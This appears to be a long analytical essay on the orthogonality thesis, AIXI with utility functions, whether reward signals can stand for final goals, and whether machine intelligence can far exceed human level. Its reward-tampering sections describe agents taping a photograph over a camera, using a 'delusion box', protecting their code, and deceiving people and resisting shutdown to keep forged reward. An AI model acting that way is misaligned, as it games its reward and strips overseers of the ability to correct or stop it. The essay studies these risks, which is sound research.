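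A utility function is continuous if, for any margin of error, a long enough opening stretch of a history determines the history's utility to within that margin. For example, an agent might assign a value of 1/2 to seeing a paperclip in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. After ten rounds, later events can change the total by at most about a thousandth.

The paper also gives an example of what goes wrong without continuity. An agent can press a button once, and pressing it in round t earns 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more round always earns slightly more, but never pressing it earns nothing, so no policy is best. The failure is mild, because an agent that presses it in round 100 earns 0.99, and waiting longer can bring the reward as close to 1 as desired.

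*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that if utility is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, given some further assumptions, one of which de Blanc admits may not be very plausible. The problem arises because short programs can describe enormous numbers. Adding twenty bits to a program divides its weight by about a million, but may multiply the number of paperclips it predicts by far more. The terms in the expected utility sum then need not shrink, so the sum may not converge. An agent that valued every paperclip equally, without limit, might therefore be unable to compare its options. Continuity prevents this, because with finitely many actions and observations a continuous utility function is always bounded. Leike and Hutter rely on similar conditions for the ordinary, reward-maximising AIXI: bounded rewards, discount weights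 with a finite total, and finitely many actions and observations.

The result is nearly trivial. Consider an agent with two possible actions and two possible observations that runs for two rounds. A deterministic policy specifies the first action and a second action for each observation, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. For any utility function, one can calculate the expected utility of all eight and pick the highest. Three rounds give 128 policies, and the number grows very quickly with more rounds, but a finite list of numbers always has a largest member. Continuity extends the conclusion to endless histories by ruling out cases like the button. The proof does not depend on which outcomes have high utility under u, so it works as well for paperclips as for human welfare.

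Though trivial, this result matters because AIXI with a utility function, if it counts as a mind, is a counterexample to a view some people hold. They think intelligence alone must lead every sufficiently intelligent mind to value its own survival above all, or the good of others. AIXI with a utility function predicts and plans as well as its mixture of hypotheses allows, yet it ranks outcomes by u alone.

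The same mathematics also shows that every deterministic policy, however stupid, is the best possible policy for some goal. Given any such policy, for example pressing one button forever, we can define a utility function that gives 1/2 for following it in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. This function is continuous, and the policy maximises it perfectly. Armstrong's conclusion needs agents that are highly intelligent as well as successful, and the existence of a maximum doesn't guarantee their intelligence.

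### One agent with many tasks, or many agents with different goals

Armstrong's published premises describe a single agent. If engineers connected AIXI's reward to a paperclip counter in a factory and to patients' recovery records in a hospital, the agent would ultimately want reward in both places. Its ability to pursue different tasks for reward does not show that for every goal there is an agent that ultimately wants to achieve it.

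The orthogonality thesis is about agents with different final goals, so it requires a separate agent for each goal, with the utility function built in. The draft's premises provide such agents, but Υ then no longer measures capability, as the example of the agent that only wants to go left showed. If "intelligence" meant Υ, the thesis would fail at the top of the scale, because only an agent that wanted reward, or had a use for it, could reach the maximum score.

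Armstrong avoids this problem by defining intelligence as efficiency at achieving the agent's own goals. But that brings back the problem of easily satisfied agents, such as the stone whose goal is to lie still. If u has the same value for every history, every policy is equally good, so the ideal maximiser of u could do nothing forever and still count as "maximally capable".

All the utility-maximising versions of AIXI weigh the same hypotheses in the same way, predict the consequences of their actions by the same calculation, and search the same set of plans. Each agent uses its utility function only to compare the predicted histories. By Bostrom's definition of intelligence, these agents are therefore equally intelligent whatever their goals. Armstrong's supercomputer physically separates prediction from the goal by putting them in different machines.

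Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses a thought experiment to connect working for a reward with wanting something for its own sake. Suppose rich aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would still grow food and do research along the way. The article claims that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use all the same reasoning without being paid. This would be false if wanting paperclips in that way required some mental defect, such as a blind spot that kept the agent from noticing how pointless they were, because the paid agent could then become more intelligent than the unpaid one.

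The argument works for ideal agents because they use the same procedure whatever their goals. AIXI with a paperclip utility function needs no blind spot to keep pursuing paperclips, since nothing it calculates could show that they are pointless. This requires defining capability as the quality of an agent's prediction and planning rather than the results it achieves. An agent that maximises a constant utility function then counts as highly intelligent even if it never does anything, like a brilliant person with no interest in acting. Some may find that odd, but the problem doesn't arise for goals such as making paperclips, which an agent can pursue well in a wide range of environments only by predicting and planning well.

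The argument from a shared procedure is weaker for agents with limited computing power. AIXI considers every hypothesis and every plan, so it never has to decide what is worth thinking about. A real machine has to choose what to learn, which details to ignore and which shortcuts to store, and the best choices depend on its goal. A machine designed to play chess might share little useful knowledge with one designed to nurse patients. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this objection in the discussion below Arbital's article. He thinks the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal, which doesn't establish how efficient a limited agent with a given goal could be.

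### From ideal agents to physical ones

Armstrong tries to answer that objection by extending the argument to agents that could exist in our world. Since even AIXI's computable variants need enormous resources, he imagines a super-agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G that tries to design and train the most effective agent for G that can run on physical hardware. If it succeeded, the resulting agent could exist in our world even though its designer could not.

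The argument works only if a competent physical agent for G is possible. A perfect designer will find a good design if there is one, but imagining the designer gives no independent reason to think that there is. For a computer of any fixed size there are finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best at achieving G in our world, but even the best may be bad. Arbital gives the example of a goal defined by a cryptographic code calculated from the quantum state of the entire universe. Nobody would know how to pursue this goal even for a vast payment, and a super-agent could not design a competent physical agent for it if no such agent were possible.

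Armstrong's better support comes from asking what a critic would have to believe. To deny the thesis, he says, is to assert that for some goal G no efficient real-world algorithm with that goal can exist. He derives six further claims from this one, including the following:

- A being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources, and with goal G itself, would fail to design such an algorithm.
- A human society would fail as well, even if it were highly motivated and had a million years, huge resources and extensive knowledge of AI.
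- A well-resourced human society that was highly motivated to achieve G directly could not do so.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient intelligence to follow G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong says these claims follow from the original denial and show how strong it is. He finds the claim about a society pursuing G directly especially hard to believe, because it contradicts what we know about human nature. He is surely right about a goal like making paperclips. People have organised themselves to build pyramids, land on the moon and mass-produce collectible toys, and a country that made paperclips its highest priority would produce a lot of them.

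But a society can work hard at something that it doesn't ultimately want. Armstrong suggests that a powerful and truthful being could motivate the designers of an algorithm with goal G by promising them great rewards for success and threatening to destroy them if they failed. They would then be designing the algorithm to save their lives, though the algorithm could still have G as its final goal. If the being instead threatened a society to make it pursue G directly, no one involved would need to have G as a final goal, and the society would stop as soon as the threat disappeared. Armstrong treats the whole society as an algorithm with goal G, and he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that test, the threatened society has the goal of making paperclips for as long as the threat lasts. The example is therefore good evidence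 that groups of people can plan competently for strange aims, but weaker evidence that they can have those aims as final goals.

The list also makes denial look more difficult than it is. The claims are hard to believe about paperclips, but to refute the claim that *any* goal is possible, a critic needs only one G for which they are true, however strange. In the draft, Armstrong said that people could take the thesis as established for theoretical agents until someone produced such a G with strong arguments, but the published version omits this. A single exotic exception would barely weaken the thesis, which covers only "more or less any" goal. To challenge it seriously, a critic would have to argue that large categories of ordinary goals are impossible. Armstrong calls this kind of claim incompleteness when discussing machines that people might build, and he accepts that his arguments work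 less well against it than against the claim that all such machines would end up with one of a few goals.

### Goals that the thesis leaves out

Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent might want to be much less efficient, or to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Like Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid, such an agent would not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. Armstrong also mentions an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement for the being it would be if it were more intelligent. A Gödel statement is a truth that a given system of reasoning cannot prove, so the target changes whenever the agent improves. He therefore excludes from the thesis all goals that intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence.

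He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use. An agent could not function as an intelligent being if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked its goal. The formal result allows such goals because AIXI has no limits on storage or time. It even allows goals that no program could represent exactly, since there are more continuous utility functions than programs. A program can approximate any of these functions to any desired accuracy by storing a table of values for all histories up to some length, but the table may be too large for any physical machine.

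Besides memory, Bostrom gives a second reason why very simple minds can't have complicated motives. An agent may not really *have* a motive unless the motive is connected to how it makes decisions, which may require processing power and perhaps intelligence. A thermostat could store a treatise on justice in its memory without having justice as its goal. Armstrong restricts his thesis to high intelligence because, he says, one can always make an agent stupider. But a machine that wanted a just society might lose that goal as it lost intelligence, so Armstrong's argument doesn't account for the gaps in the low-intelligence half of Bostrom's graph, where minds are too simple to have some goals.

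Armstrong and the Arbital article both allow goals that merely seem silly, and Armstrong also allows some that are impossible to achieve. He says an agent could aim to disprove a basic rule of logic and would soon realise that this meant proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Arbital instead ties the thesis to how tractable a goal is. No one can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so we would learn nothing about an agent's intelligence from its failure to do so. The article also excludes goals that specify how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

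With enough exclusions, the thesis would become true by definition. To prevent this, Arbital restricts what "tractable" means in the claim that an agent can be as capable as its goal is tractable. The word must refer only to the problem of finding actions that achieve the goal in the outside world. Suppose paperclips were easy to make, but any very intelligent agent found it unusually hard to *go on* wanting them or to build successors that wanted them. According to the article, this discovery would count against the thesis, and a defender could not exclude the case by calling the goal intractable.

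A sceptical commenter below the article develops this point with the example of circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Defenders exclude these because an agent with them has no consistent goal to maximise, but a better understanding of intelligence might reveal other restrictions. The commenter thinks the thesis is probably false if "any goal" means any goal that present knowledge allows, and a tautology if it means any goal that a powerful agent can have.

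An exclusion is fair if people can apply it before they know whether an intelligent agent could have the goal. The ban on goals about the agent's own intelligence is fair because it depends only on the goal's content. The limit on complexity is vaguer, since what counts as feasible depends on the machine, but it clearly allows any goal that takes a few pages to write down. So on any reasonable reading, the thesis covers the goal of making paperclips. If that goal proved incompatible with high intelligence, defenders of the thesis would have to admit they were wrong.

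### Versions of the thesis

The weakest reading of Bostrom's statement that intelligence and final goals "can freely vary" is that the combinations are possible in principle. Bostrom describes each point on his graph, apart from the exceptions, as a "logically possible" agent. AIXI with a utility function supports this reading for ideal agents and for goals that a continuous function of histories can express. Such a function can value seeing paperclips, but it is unclear whether it can capture a concern for paperclips that the agent will never observe. The thesis requires only that some possible design can hold a given goal, so finding one design that cannot hold it does not refute the thesis.

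Arbital distinguishes this weak form from a strong one, in which an agent's goal need not make it complicated, inefficient or defective in any way. The article points to mathematical designs for agents that can reason about themselves and keep a freely chosen utility function. The most recent design as of early 2017 had a computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially, so a small increase in the size of a problem could multiply the time enormously. The article argues that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing conscious life must explain why engineers could make such designs practical for that goal but not for making paperclips. This is a fair challenge to someone who expects all minds to share one goal, but it is less of a problem for Christiano, who suspects only that some goals take more resources to pursue than others. For example, an agent with a complex goal may have to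 use slightly more of its resources to keep its parts working towards that goal.

Whether a loss of efficiency refutes the strong form depends partly on how the thesis is defined. One participant in the discussion would count it as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as efficient at thinking as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which the gap shrinks to nothing as agents become more sophisticated. He calculates that a 5% loss would have a modest practical effect. If two projects compete to be more productive, and their productivity typically varies by a factor of two for unrelated reasons, a project with this loss still wins about 48% of the time. AIXI can't be used to determine the size of the loss for any real goal, because its computing resources are unlimited.

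A more demanding version says that the combinations are possible in every environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, call this the strong thesis. Their weak thesis says that each combination is possible in at least some environment. (Arbital uses "strong" for a different claim, about efficiency.) The paper argues that the strong thesis fails when other agents can see a machine's goals.

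For example, suppose Alice's help would let a machine make ten more paperclips, and the machine promises her a reward that would leave it with three fewer. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it does better by breaking the promise once Alice has helped. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the machine gets nothing. If it visibly rewrites its goals so that it also wants to keep its promises, Alice helps and the machine gains seven paperclips overall. Its original goal therefore gives it a reason to adopt a different one, and a more intelligent machine is more likely to notice this. Bostrom had already listed such bargains as situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals.

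Miller and colleagues expect the effect to depend on competition. They accept the full orthogonality thesis for a machine far more powerful than everyone around it, because it has no need to change its goals. A machine with a few powerful rivals would probably modify its goals somewhat. If many evenly matched machines were struggling to survive, each would replace almost all of its original goal with one that made others treat it well, and their goals would become nearly identical. This last prediction is speculative, because it assumes that machines can reliably inspect one another's goals and that small disadvantages are fatal.

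The argument from AIXI can't test whether an agent would last among rivals that can read its goals. In Hutter's framework, an environment receives only the agent's actions, so no one in it can read the agent's utility function, u. An optimal policy for u exists in every environment in the framework, but only because the framework leaves out environments where others can read u. Someone might still be able to build a paperclip maximiser among rivals that could read its mind, but whether it would last depends on competition, which a proof that an optimal policy exists does not address.

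Other people care mainly about whether engineers could build an agent with a chosen goal, which Bostrom's thesis does not guarantee. Armstrong likewise says that his results do not prove the thesis for agents that people could build, although he thinks they make it more likely. For those agents he makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible final goals extremely little. He argues for this claim separately, based on how people might build such machines.

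Neither Bostrom's thesis nor the argument from AIXI implies that an agent's intelligence is statistically unrelated to its goals, though the word "orthogonal" also suggests this. People of almost any ordinary height can have almost any ordinary weight, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Similarly, every combination of intelligence and goal could be possible even if most intelligent machines had similar goals, perhaps because their builders wanted similar things or because some goals were easier to instil. Bostrom remarks that simple goals would be easier to build than human ones, which is a reason to expect some goals to be more common than others.

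Armstrong offers one piece of evidence about how often intelligence and values go together, though it concerns people. He lists eminent scientists and mathematicians, including humanitarians such as Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and Philipp Lenard and Ted Kaczynski, whom he places among those who did evil. The list shows that great ability does not guarantee good character in people, but it cannot show that the two are unrelated even in humans, because Armstrong picked the names for their variety and did not compare them with people of ordinary ability.

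## Whether a reward signal can stand for a final goal

The argument from AIXI relies on Armstrong's premise that a designer can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal. Critics can object that an agent that maximises a signal has the signal as its goal, rather than the state of the world its designers meant the signal to measure, and that some preferences have no equivalent reward. Replacing the reward with a utility function answers much of the first objection. The second permanently excludes some goals, but the goal of making paperclips is not one of them.

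### How an agent comes to prefer its own signal

Suppose engineers want a machine to keep a bin full of paperclips. A camera points at the bin, and a computer sends the machine a reward of 1 each round that the picture shows a full bin and 0 otherwise. As long as the machine cannot touch the camera, it earns the most reward by filling the bin. If it can tape a photograph of a full bin over the lens, it can earn the same reward without filling the bin.

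An agent like AIXI would discover the use of the photograph by ordinary reasoning. It considers two hypotheses, that reward depends on the clips in the bin and that reward depends on the picture. Both fit everything it has observed, because the picture has always matched the bin. Their predictions differ only for what would happen if it taped up the photograph. Suppose that honest work earns an average of 0.8 per round and that the agent gives the picture hypothesis a probability of p. Taping up the photograph then has an expected reward of p per round, so the agent prefers it once p exceeds 0.8. It may try the photograph much sooner, because one trial risks little reward and success would increase its reward in every later round. If the trial works, the agent drops the bin hypothesis and has no further reason to make paperclips. The agent has made no mistake, because it predicted its rewards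 correctly and increased them.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe the problem with reward signals as an inability to tell a message from what it refers to. People send a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. If people reward the agent when bins are full, for example, sending more of these rewards does not help, because each is also a case of sending a reward.

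The argument depends on several assumptions. Cohen and colleagues consider an advanced agent that must learn its goal and plan in an unknown environment. According to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, they also assume that it would probably beat a less capable opponent, here the people protecting the reward, at any game it could win. An agent limited to a few simple actions might have no way to interfere with the reward. The agent must also take the picture hypothesis seriously. An agent certain from the start that only clips bring reward would have no use for the photograph, but its designers would have had to build in that certainty, since rewards could not have taught it.

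Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), had given a more formal argument about agents modelled closely on AIXI. (The article *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar, earlier argument about AIXI itself.) Ring and Orseau add a "delusion box" to the environment, and every observation passes through it before reaching the agent. Each action has two parts. One acts on the world, and the other is a program that the box applies to the incoming observations, so the agent can replace them with any others.

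Let p now be the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but it does not use it. By using the box, the agent can expect at least p, because it receives the full reward of 1 if the box is there. Without using it, the agent can expect at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes full reward in every world that has no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

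p > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is about 0.83 if r̄ is 0.8 and about 0.67 if r̄ is 0.5. An agent that is already doing well needs more confidence, but some level of confidence is enough whenever r̄ is below 1.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident as necessary, that the rest of the environment cannot access the program in the box, and that nothing can destroy the agent. They call most of their results "arguments" rather than proofs. The assumption about exploration matters because some reference machines keep AIXI from exploring at all.

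They then drop the assumption that the agent is indestructible and let the environment rewrite its code. In a simplified case, the agent's program either stays intact or becomes a "simpleton" that gets no reward. While intact, the agent can get full reward from the box, so it can lose reward only by losing its code. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. If engineers had trained one such agent to make paperclips and another to nurse patients, both would end up protecting their code.

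*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an agent that tampers with its reward signal benefits only until people notice and undo the tampering. The agent would therefore have reasons to deceive them and to keep them from turning it off. Before tampering, it might do its assigned task only to avoid suspicion. The paper contrasts this agent with a simpler one that merely associates high reward with doing what people want.

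This contrast is awkward for Armstrong's premise. Both agents maximise reward, but the simpler one fills the bin and the more intelligent one tapes up the photograph. The orthogonality thesis requires that a highly intelligent agent can still want paperclips, but a reward signal may produce agents that make paperclips only until they are intelligent enough to get the reward without making any.

Legg and Hutter noticed the difficulty when they defended their limit on total reward. They write that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment. In people this interpretation is internal, like the pain of touching something hot, so perhaps it should be part of the agent. But an agent in complete control of its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs, and their framework would become meaningless. They therefore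 prefer, in principle, a separate goal system.

A machine may be able to tamper with its goal system even if a diagram shows the two as separate. The camera and the computer that sends the reward are already a separate goal system, but the machine can still reach the lens. If taping the photograph in front of the lens brings the maximum reward, the machine gets the maximum score on Υ even though the bin is empty.

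### Utility functions in place of rewards

An agent without a reward can still deceive itself if it judges success by what it observes. One of Ring and Orseau's agents has a goal instead of a reward, and its utility is 1 when its observations show that it has reached the goal. It too uses the delusion box, to show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. This leaves it worse informed than the reward-maximising agent, which can forge its reward and leave its other observations unchanged. An agent that wants to predict its observations also uses the box, to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because forged observations teach it little about the world.

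Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes basing utility on what the agent believes about the world. He was responding to Ring and Orseau and to Daniel Dewey's 2011 argument that reward-based agents would alter their environments to get rewards whether or not they achieved their designers' goals. In Hibbard's example, his dogs are out of sight and silent, so he infers that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as his mental model represents them, not about the sight of them. A film about happy dogs would not reassure him, because he knows it is make-believe.

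Hibbard's agent evaluates a history h in two steps. It first finds the program q that best explains h, taking into account both how well the program fits and how short it is. The program has internal states, which can represent things the agent does not observe directly, such as the contents of the bin. The agent then calculates

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

where z runs over the possible histories of those internal states, and u_q is the utility of each combination of h and z. In other words, the agent averages over what might really have happened, given everything it has seen and done.

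Suppose a full bin has a utility of 1 and any other bin 0. If the agent works, the bin will be full with probability 0.8. If it tapes up the photograph instead, the probability is 0.1. An agent that values the picture expects 1 from the photograph and 0.8 from work. Hibbard's agent would remember taping up the photograph, so it knows that the picture would look the same whatever was in the bin. It values the photograph at 0.1 and goes to work. This repair works only if the history includes the agent's actions, because the observations alone could be the same whether the agent had filled the bin or taped up the photograph.

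Such an agent could also try to change its utility function to one that valued photographs. Hibbard shows that, under some usual assumptions, it would not choose to. It would judge the change by its present utility function, and a future self that was content with photographs would leave the bin empty. (The bargains that Miller and colleagues describe are different, because there other agents reward the change.)

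Hibbard gives two examples, but no general proof, to support the claim that these agents will not delude themselves. The method also requires designers to know something about the environment in advance, because otherwise they could not write a utility function. In chess, they know everything relevant and can write the function directly. In the physical world, they know only part of what is relevant. They could, for instance, supply descriptions or pictures of paperclips and leave the agent to find something in its learned model that matches them. If nothing matched, the agent would fail or keep searching.

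A commenter on *Save the princess: a tale of AIXI and utility* raises a harder problem. The agent selects models that predict its sensory inputs correctly, not models that get utilities right. One program might describe a bin of paperclips in front of a camera, and another only the camera's pictures. If both predict the same pictures and the second is shorter, the agent will prefer it, although it contains no paperclips to value. Hibbard acknowledges in a note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that agents without one would have much simpler failures. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while drying his hair. This reply works for errors that lead to wrong predictions, but not for two models that predict the same observations but posit different causes for them.

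### AIXI without a reward signal

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that a model-based utility function is still a function of the whole history, because the agent derives its model from the history. The result that AIXI has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function therefore applies to Hibbard's agents if their utility function is continuous. Hibbard keeps utility between 0 and 1 in every round and discounts later rounds so that the weights have a finite total. Events after a late enough round can then hardly change the overall value, so the function is continuous. An ideal agent can thus have a goal that includes paperclips it will never see, because its utility can depend on its estimate of how many there are.

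Cole Wyeth and Hutter proved that result in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They cite Cohen and colleagues' argument as a reason to want agents with adjustable final goals. Their version can leave out the reward and make the utility function part of the agent's definition, so the agent has no reward channel to seize. But their version does not require the utility function to be sensible, and if the designer chose one that valued pictures of full bins, the agent would still tape up the photograph.

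The change also requires designers to decide how to value a history that breaks off, because no algorithm can exclude every program that stops producing observations. The probabilities of the possible next observations may therefore add up to less than 1. For example, if the mixture assigns 0.5 to a full bin and 0.3 to an empty one, 0.2 is left unassigned.

One interpretation is that the missing 0.2 is the chance that the history ends, which researchers often describe as the agent's death. The utility function must then assign a value to ending. If a full bin is worth 1, an empty one 0 and an ending 0.9, the expected utility is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.68. Another interpretation is that the 0.2 reflects ignorance, so the true chance of a full bin could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. Wyeth and Hutter study a rule that uses the worst case, which gives an expected utility of 0.5.

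*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats the missing probability in a model whose probabilities sum to less than one as the agent's chance of dying. It shows that death in this sense is equivalent to a state in which the agent receives zero reward forever. With ordinary rewards, the value of death therefore depends on a seemingly arbitrary choice of scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, but if they run from −1 to 0, it is the best.

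In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a dangerous action with a reward of 2 but a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe action. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent now prefers the dangerous action, even though the difference between the two rewards is the same. A utility function avoids this reversal by giving endings an explicit value.

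Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually corresponds to a real chance of death, and they do not think ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst. They also plan to study a wider class of utility functions. Their theory does not explain how to write a utility function for paperclips, and in it the agent's actions cannot change the function. A physical machine would have to store its utility function somewhere, perhaps in memory it could alter.

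### Preferences that no reward can express

A designer might be unable to express some goals as rewards, even if no agent could tamper with the reward signal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Whether this is true depends on what the reward can be based on.

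In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no *Markov reward* can express. A Markov reward depends on the agent's current situation and action but not on its earlier history. In one of these tasks, the agent has two actions in each of two states and must use each action in exactly one state. For example, a machine that goes back and forth between two rooms must always use a red tool in one room and a blue tool in the other, but it doesn't matter which tool goes with which room.

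Let the rewards in room 1 be a for red and b for blue, and the rewards in room 2 be c for red and d for blue. The machine has four fixed policies:

| Tool in room 1 | Tool in room 2 | Acceptable | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable totals would have the larger sum, which is impossible. Discounting does not help, because it changes the weight of each room equally for all four policies.

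Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of these sets, and the share was smaller when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where an agent will operate may therefore be unable to choose the right reward.

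But the two-room task is easy to express if the reward can depend on the past. The designer can reward the machine whenever the tool it uses in room 2 differs from the one it last used in room 1. Rewards in AIXI's environments can depend on the entire history, so this example does not refute Armstrong's premise.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences do have an equivalent reward. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles between histories. Their first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed:

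- **Completeness:** the goal ranks any two options, possibly as equal.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing both options with the same chance of a third outcome does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. (This is a different condition from the continuity of a utility function.)

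A goal that meets these conditions has a utility function u over finite histories, and the designer can turn it into a reward signal by giving the agent the change in u at each step. For example, if a new paperclip raises the utility of the history from 0.5 to 0.75, the agent receives a reward of 0.25. Calculating this reward may require a complete memory of the past.

A Markov reward requires a fifth condition. Putting the same step before two continuations must not reverse the agent's preference between them, though it may shrink the difference by a factor that depends on the step. The two-room task violates this condition, since blue is the better continuation after red, and red is better after blue. The argument from AIXI does not need this condition, because its utility functions can depend on the whole history.

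Goals that break one of the first four conditions limit the argument, and some of them seem sensible. Suppose a factory owner wants as many paperclips as possible, provided that average power use stays at or below 10 units. Plan A makes 100 clips with 10 units, and plan B makes 300 with 14, so the owner must choose A. Plan C makes no clips and uses 4 units. Now suppose the owner must choose between two coin flips, one that selects A or C and one that selects B or C. The first averages 50 clips and 7 units, and the second averages 150 clips and 9 units. Both are within the limit, so the owner prefers the second. This violates independence, so no utility function can reproduce these choices. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. A designer could instead forbid any single run from using more than 10 units, which a utility function can express, but that is a different goal.

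*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward cannot represent goals that allow for incomparable or incommensurable values. Someone may think that neither justice nor mercy is better than the other, and that they are not equally good either. A single number cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can capture any set of deterministic policies. In the two-room task, one reward could count uses of the red tool and another uses of the blue tool, with a minimum for each. But AIXI maximises one quantity, so Armstrong's argument still does not cover such goals.

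Even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot distinguish between two policies that differ only in a situation the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues give an example, and Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies that lead to the same histories are equally good. Someone might still want an agent that *would* refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. This preference is about the agent's character rather than anything that happens, so it resembles the goals about an agent's own thinking that Arbital excludes.

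### The goals that remain

Armstrong's switch from utility functions to reward signals weakened his argument, because a reward-maximising AIXI has reward as its only final goal. The version with utility functions covers every final goal that a continuous utility function over histories can express. These goals include making paperclips and curing patients, whether the agent observes the results or infers them, as long as the value of distant events shrinks quickly enough.

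A goal's structure, rather than its subject, determines whether the argument from AIXI covers it. The argument does not cover wanting either paperclips or human welfare without limit, or wanting either one subject to a cap on average power use. The exclusions therefore do not support the view that intelligence favours kind goals over pointless ones. However, they may affect human values more than simple artificial ones. If some human values really are incomparable, the argument shows that an ideal agent could want paperclips but not that it could want exactly what people want.

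## The argument that machine intelligence can far exceed the human level

The orthogonality thesis would matter much less if machines could never become more capable than people. A machine that wanted only paperclips but planned no better than an office clerk would be easy to stop. Legg, Hutter and their colleagues have also argued that machines could become far more intelligent than people. Their argument needs four premises:

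1. Intelligence lies on a single scale, which ranks any two agents.
2. The scale has a known maximum, AIXI, and people are far below it.
3. Computable agents can fill the range between people and AIXI.
4. Nothing special about the human level would stop machines there.

The premises come from works published between 2007 and 2026. Legg and Hutter (2007) defined the scale and its maximum but did not determine the human score. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg argued that the human brain is not the most intelligent machine possible. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter asked how far the scale extends above the human level. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the scale to describe how machines might develop after reaching the human level, in a report published in June 2026 and since revised.

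Their continuum ends at AIXI, with human-level AI and superintelligence along the way. Human-level AI, which they call AGI, does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually all areas of human activity. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The date matters because people's tools keep improving, and without a cutoff the experts could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

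Neither landmark is a particular value of Υ. The report assumes only that human-level AI and superintelligence would have very different scores.

### Whether one number can rank people and machines

An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it is a poor measure for machines that might perform many orders of magnitude better and whose typical ability changes every year. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure, one where an agent's score does not depend on how others perform. Υ gives every agent such a score, from one that acts at random up to AIXI.

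If the No Free Lunch theorem applied to Υ, the argument would fail, because every machine, even one that guessed at random, would rank equal to people. The theorem does not apply because Υ weights environments unequally, but different weights could reverse the ranking of a person and a machine.

Suppose there are only three tasks: finding patterns in symbols, proving theorems and comforting a frightened child. A person scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 on them, and a machine scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If the tasks are weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the machine scores higher overall, 0.79 to 0.51. If they are weighted 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the person scores higher, 0.81 to 0.25.

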